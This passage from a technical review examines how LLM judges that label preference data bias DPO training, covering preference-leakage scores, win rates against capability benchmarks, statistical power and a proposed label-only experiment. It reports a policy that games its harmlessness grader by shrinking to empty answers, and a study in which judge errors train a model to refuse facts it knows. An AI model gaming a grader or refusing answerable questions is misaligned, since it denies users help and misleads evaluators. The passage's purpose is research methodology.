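In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues used SFT to train a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. They then took the students two at a time and had the models that had taught them compare their answers. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, the *preference leakage score* is

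$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right], \qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \quad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student's answers 60% of the time, and Gemini prefers that same student's answers 40% of the time. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above average, so the score is 20%. When the students are this evenly matched, the score equals the difference in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student.

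These are the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B as the student, averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2:

| How the student learned | How the grader is related to the data source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Same model | 23.6% |
| SFT | Data source descends from the grader | 19.3–22.3% |
| SFT | Same family and series | 8.9% |
| SFT | Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| DPO | Same model | 5.2% |
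| Examples in the prompt, no training | Same model | −2.7% |

For DPO, each judge only labelled pairs of answers, and the student had already had SFT on human-written text. The lower score makes sense because an SFT student copies its teacher's wording, while a DPO labeller need not write any of the text. Still, a five-point leak is larger than many of the differences between labellers in the DPO experiments.

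The DPO figure is uncertain. It combines 7.7% on Arena-Hard with 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2, for one student and one pair of judges. If the judges disagree on 30% of AlpacaEval's questions, chance could easily produce the 2.7%. Leakage also varied between pairs of judges. Even with SFT, the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored only −0.1% with one student and 1.7% with the other, and every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. A positive score doesn't show which judge is wrong, since it only compares the judges with each other.

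When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse, although a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the leakage therefore seems to come from style, and hiding the models' names from the grader won't remove it.

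Later studies of related biases disagree. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with SFT on dental hygiene coaching written by Claude. None of their five judges met the criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. This is weak evidence of no leakage because the study was small and its criterion strict. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked eight answers and placed the two from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did.

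In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from four model families compared the families' answers to 194 prompts. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers showed that the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, and the average over all four families was 6.7. Adding human labels as a control did not reduce the effect. Comparing how much each judge favoured its own family over the others instead gave the Qwen judge an apparent bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none, because that measure mixes bias with answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that uncertainty can also look like favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a question may pick its own wrong answer at random.

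### Win rates and capability benchmarks

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, recorded both win rates and standard benchmarks while varying the labeller from DeBERTa, a small and old reward model, to GPT-5. They used *online DPO*, a form of iterative DPO with many short rounds. They mainly wanted to know whether choosing informative pairs beats choosing pairs at random, and found that it brought little benefit for about 20 times the computing time.

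The table shows results for two policies trained to be harmless, using randomly chosen pairs. Each win rate is against the policy's own SFT version. The benchmark columns show the change in average accuracy, in points, on seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Labeller | Qwen3 1.7B, win rate | Qwen3 1.7B, benchmarks | Gemma 2B, win rate | Gemma 2B, benchmarks |
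|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 97.9% ± 1.3 | −5.3 ± 1.5 | 78.9% ± 32.3 | −12.4 ± 14.1 |
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 60.2% ± 4.9 | 0.0 ± 0.9 | 54.9% ± 19.9 | −9.6 ± 15.9 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | +1.2 ± 0.1 | 73.6% ± 2.9 | +0.3 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.1% ± 1.2 | +0.5 ± 0.3 | 68.5% ± 2.2 | +0.3 ± 0.1 |

For Qwen3, the labeller with the highest win rate also did the most damage to the benchmark scores. In a more extreme case, a Gemma policy trained with Beaver's labels went from answers averaging 206 characters before training to 4 characters after 300 steps, and by step 500 it wrote nothing. Its win rate at that point was above 70%, presumably because an empty answer can't be harmful.

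The win rates in different rows aren't comparable. The paper mentions a separate judge for evaluation in one place, but it describes the win rates as coming from the judge used in each setting, usually the labeller itself. DeBERTa's 97.9% and Skywork's 60.9% are therefore on different scales. The same problem affects the GPT-5 models that labelled data for Qwen2.5 7B. Their win rates were 53.4% for the smallest model, 58.1% for the middle one, GPT-5 mini, and 54.7% for the largest, while the benchmark averages moved by no more than 0.3 points. GPT-5 mini's higher win rate could mean either that it labelled the data best or that it graded most leniently, and these figures can't distinguish the two.

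Weak labellers did not always cause damage. When the goal was helpfulness, policies trained on DeBERTa's labels had win rates of 89% to 96% and gained 0.8 to 2.2 points on the benchmarks. On UltraFeedback prompts, all three small policies improved with DeBERTa's labels and lost 9 to 10 points on average with Skywork's, although Skywork is the stronger reward model. The standard deviations there were 16 to 18 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed.

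Ordinary offline DPO can show a similar conflict. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), when DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was highest, its benchmark scores were about 1.5% below those of a competing method. Benchmarks can help detect this kind of damage, but they can't replace other grading. A multiple-choice test of common sense doesn't measure harmlessness, for example, so a higher win rate with unchanged benchmark scores could still reflect a real improvement.

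### How large a difference has to be

Even an unbiased grader has to work with a limited number of questions. AlpacaEval has 805. If a policy wins about half of them, the standard error of its win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} = 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. The difference between two separately measured policies has a standard error of 2.5 points, because both measurements contain errors. To be significant at the 5% level, the difference has to be 1.96 times as large, or about 4.9 points. If the true difference is exactly 4.9 points, a study of this size will detect it only half the time.

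A *paired comparison* can be more precise when both policies answer the same questions. Questions on which both win or both lose cancel out, so a question that is easy for every policy adds no noise. If $q$ is the share of questions on which the outcomes differ, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{q/n}$ for $n$ questions. The table shows how many points apart two policies near 50% must be to tell them apart.

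| Comparison | Arena-Hard, 500 prompts | AlpacaEval, 805 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate measurements | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Paired, outcomes differ on 30% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Paired, outcomes differ on 20% | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Paired, outcomes differ on 10% | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Mukherjee and Sitaram used a paired test to compare their probe with a judge's own verdicts on 590 items. The probe was 4.9 points more accurate (p = 0.005). If they had treated the results as two separate samples, the gap would have had to be 5.1 points to be significant.

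Detecting a one-point difference between two models takes about 19,000 questions if each model is measured separately, or 7,700 if they are compared question by question and their outcomes differ on 20% of the questions. Most reported differences between good judges are therefore too small for the usual chat benchmarks to detect.

More questions don't remove the variation between training runs. Two policies trained on identical labels will differ if the data arrives in a different order. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with the GPT-5 labellers, the standard deviation between runs was between 0.1 and 2.7 points. If it is 1.5 points, two single runs can differ by 4 points even when the labels are equally good. With five runs for each set of labels, a gap of more than about 2 points between the averages is unlikely to come from this variation alone. Repeated runs also reveal collapses. Beaver's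 figure for Gemma in the table above, −9.6 ± 15.9, is consistent with two runs that barely changed and a third that lost 28 points.

Correlations across a few judges are also weak evidence, because each judge is only one data point. With five judges, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and with eight it has to exceed 0.71. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study needs about 29 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and they have to be independent models, not variants of two or three. Changing the labels directly is a better use of computing power than training a policy for each of 29 judges.

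### A test that varies only the labels

A better experiment would fix the prompts, the answers, the pairs and the training settings. It would use two pools of pairs, one with both answers from the policy itself and one with answers from a larger and a smaller model. This would also test whether the judge matters more for on-policy data. Researchers would choose the pairs before any judge saw them and keep all of them, including those on which a judge changes its mind when the order changes. They would then label each pool in several ways:

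1. With gold labels, which show the most that better labelling could achieve on these pairs.
2. With random labels, which show what DPO does to the policy when the labels carry no information.
3. By model size, in the mixed pool only.
4. With four judges, after measuring each judge's accuracy on these same pairs.
5. With gold labels flipped at random until they are exactly as accurate as each judge's.
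6. With gold labels flipped to the accuracy of one of the judges, but only where the shorter answer is better.

The random labels are easy to overlook. When Geng and colleagues tested their headings, reversed labels and pairs with no difference showed that DPO alone wasn't responsible for the gain. With gold and random labels as the two ends of a scale, a judge's result becomes a share of the possible benefit:

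$$\frac{Q_{\text{judge}}-Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{gold}}-Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $Q$ is the average quality of the policies trained on each set of labels. If random labels give 50, gold labels 60 and a judge's labels 57, the judge's labels give 70% of the improvement that gold labels give over random ones. The ratio is unreliable if gold labels are barely better than random ones, but that would also show that the choice of labels hardly matters for those pairs.

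Comparing each judge with its randomly flipped counterpart tests whether accuracy alone determines how good the trained policy is. If both train equally good policies, the pattern of the judge's errors doesn't matter. The judge could train a better policy than its counterpart if its errors fall mostly on close pairs, where they do little harm, or a worse one if they correlate with a feature such as response length.

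Yue and Vance (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with GRPO in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. Over 814 training runs, they taught models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", adjusting the judges so that each accepted the same share of answers. At the strictest setting, Llama 3.1 8B learned to refuse 89% to 98% of the questions about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, that it could answer before training. Training with an answer key plus random rejections, set to produce as many refusals overall, made it refuse only 50% of them.

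To find the cause, they copied one judge's rejections onto the 750 training questions and edited the verdicts on twelve correct answers about former states. With all twelve accepted, Llama refused to name 31% of the capitals that it had known and that were not in training. With all twelve rejected, it refused 97%. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss. It is unknown whether DPO would spread a few errors as widely, but the same editing would work on a DPO file. This is also a reason to grade policies separately on the kinds of question that a judge gets wrong.

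The gold labels are harder to obtain. For mathematics and code, a program can supply them. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question from one model and paired right answers with wrong ones. On average, the reward models and LLM judges they tested picked the right answer in only 56% to 69% of these pairs, so the pairs are hard enough to show differences between good and bad labellers. For open-ended questions, several people would have to label each pair.

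Training would be the cheaper part. Four judges, their four flipped counterparts, and the gold, random and length-biased labels make 11 sets of labels for each pool, and the size rule adds a twelfth for one of them. Training on each set five times would take 115 runs. With 20,000 pairs per run, at the training speed of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, all 115 runs would take about 85 hours on eight GPUs. The researchers should fix $\beta$ and the stopping point in advance, or allow every set of labels the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a set could produce a better model because it received more tuning.

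Developers also use judges to choose which answers to pair, so a second experiment could let each judge pick the best and worst of eight answers. Comparing the results with those from the fixed pairs would show how much of a judge's value comes from choosing the pairs.

### Who should grade the policies

Human votes are the most direct check on open-ended answers. If people truly prefer one policy's answers 53% of the time, about 2,200 blind votes give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. But voters have biases too. When Frick and colleagues adjusted their human votes for style, judge accuracy predicted the results slightly less well, so part of the original relationship may have come from judges and voters liking the same formatting. Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem but cover less of what a chat model does.

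LLM judges can extend the grading to more answers if they are unrelated to every labeller and to the models that wrote the answers. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) used one judge's scores to train models to rank children's stories, then evaluated the models with a judge from another family. They also followed the sensible rule of never using the second judge to tune settings, choose prompts, stop training or select a model. A developer who uses the final grader to pick the best of ten checkpoints breaks this rule, even if that grader labelled no training data.

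Each of the main DPO comparisons meets some of the conditions. In this table, "no" under repeated runs means the comparison gives one result for each set of labels.

| Comparison | Same answers | Same pairs | Reference labels | Equal accuracy, different errors | Repeated runs | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Alon and Metzler, artificial noise | Yes | Yes | Gold, random | Yes, but not tied to length or style | Yes | Source of the gold labels |
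| Lambert and colleagues, five judges | Yes | No | None | No | No | Mostly checkable tests |
| Frick and colleagues, nine reward models | Yes | No | None | No | No | People |
| Yu and colleagues, RISE-Judge | Yes | No | None | No | No | One of the labellers |
| Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o against model size | Yes | Yes | Size rule | No | No | Mostly checkable tests |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram, verdict and probe | Yes | Yes | Gold | No | One setting | Gold labels, ranking only |
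| Shinoda and colleagues, nine labellers | Yes | No | None | Partly | No | Mostly unrelated LLM judges |
| Oh and colleagues, online DPO | No | No | None | No | Yes | Usually the labeller, plus checkable tests |

Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiment meets the most conditions, but it compared kinds of artificial noise rather than real judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram's experiment would be the easiest to complete because it already has fixed pairs and gold labels. It mainly needs random labels, more training runs and independent grading of the policies' answers.
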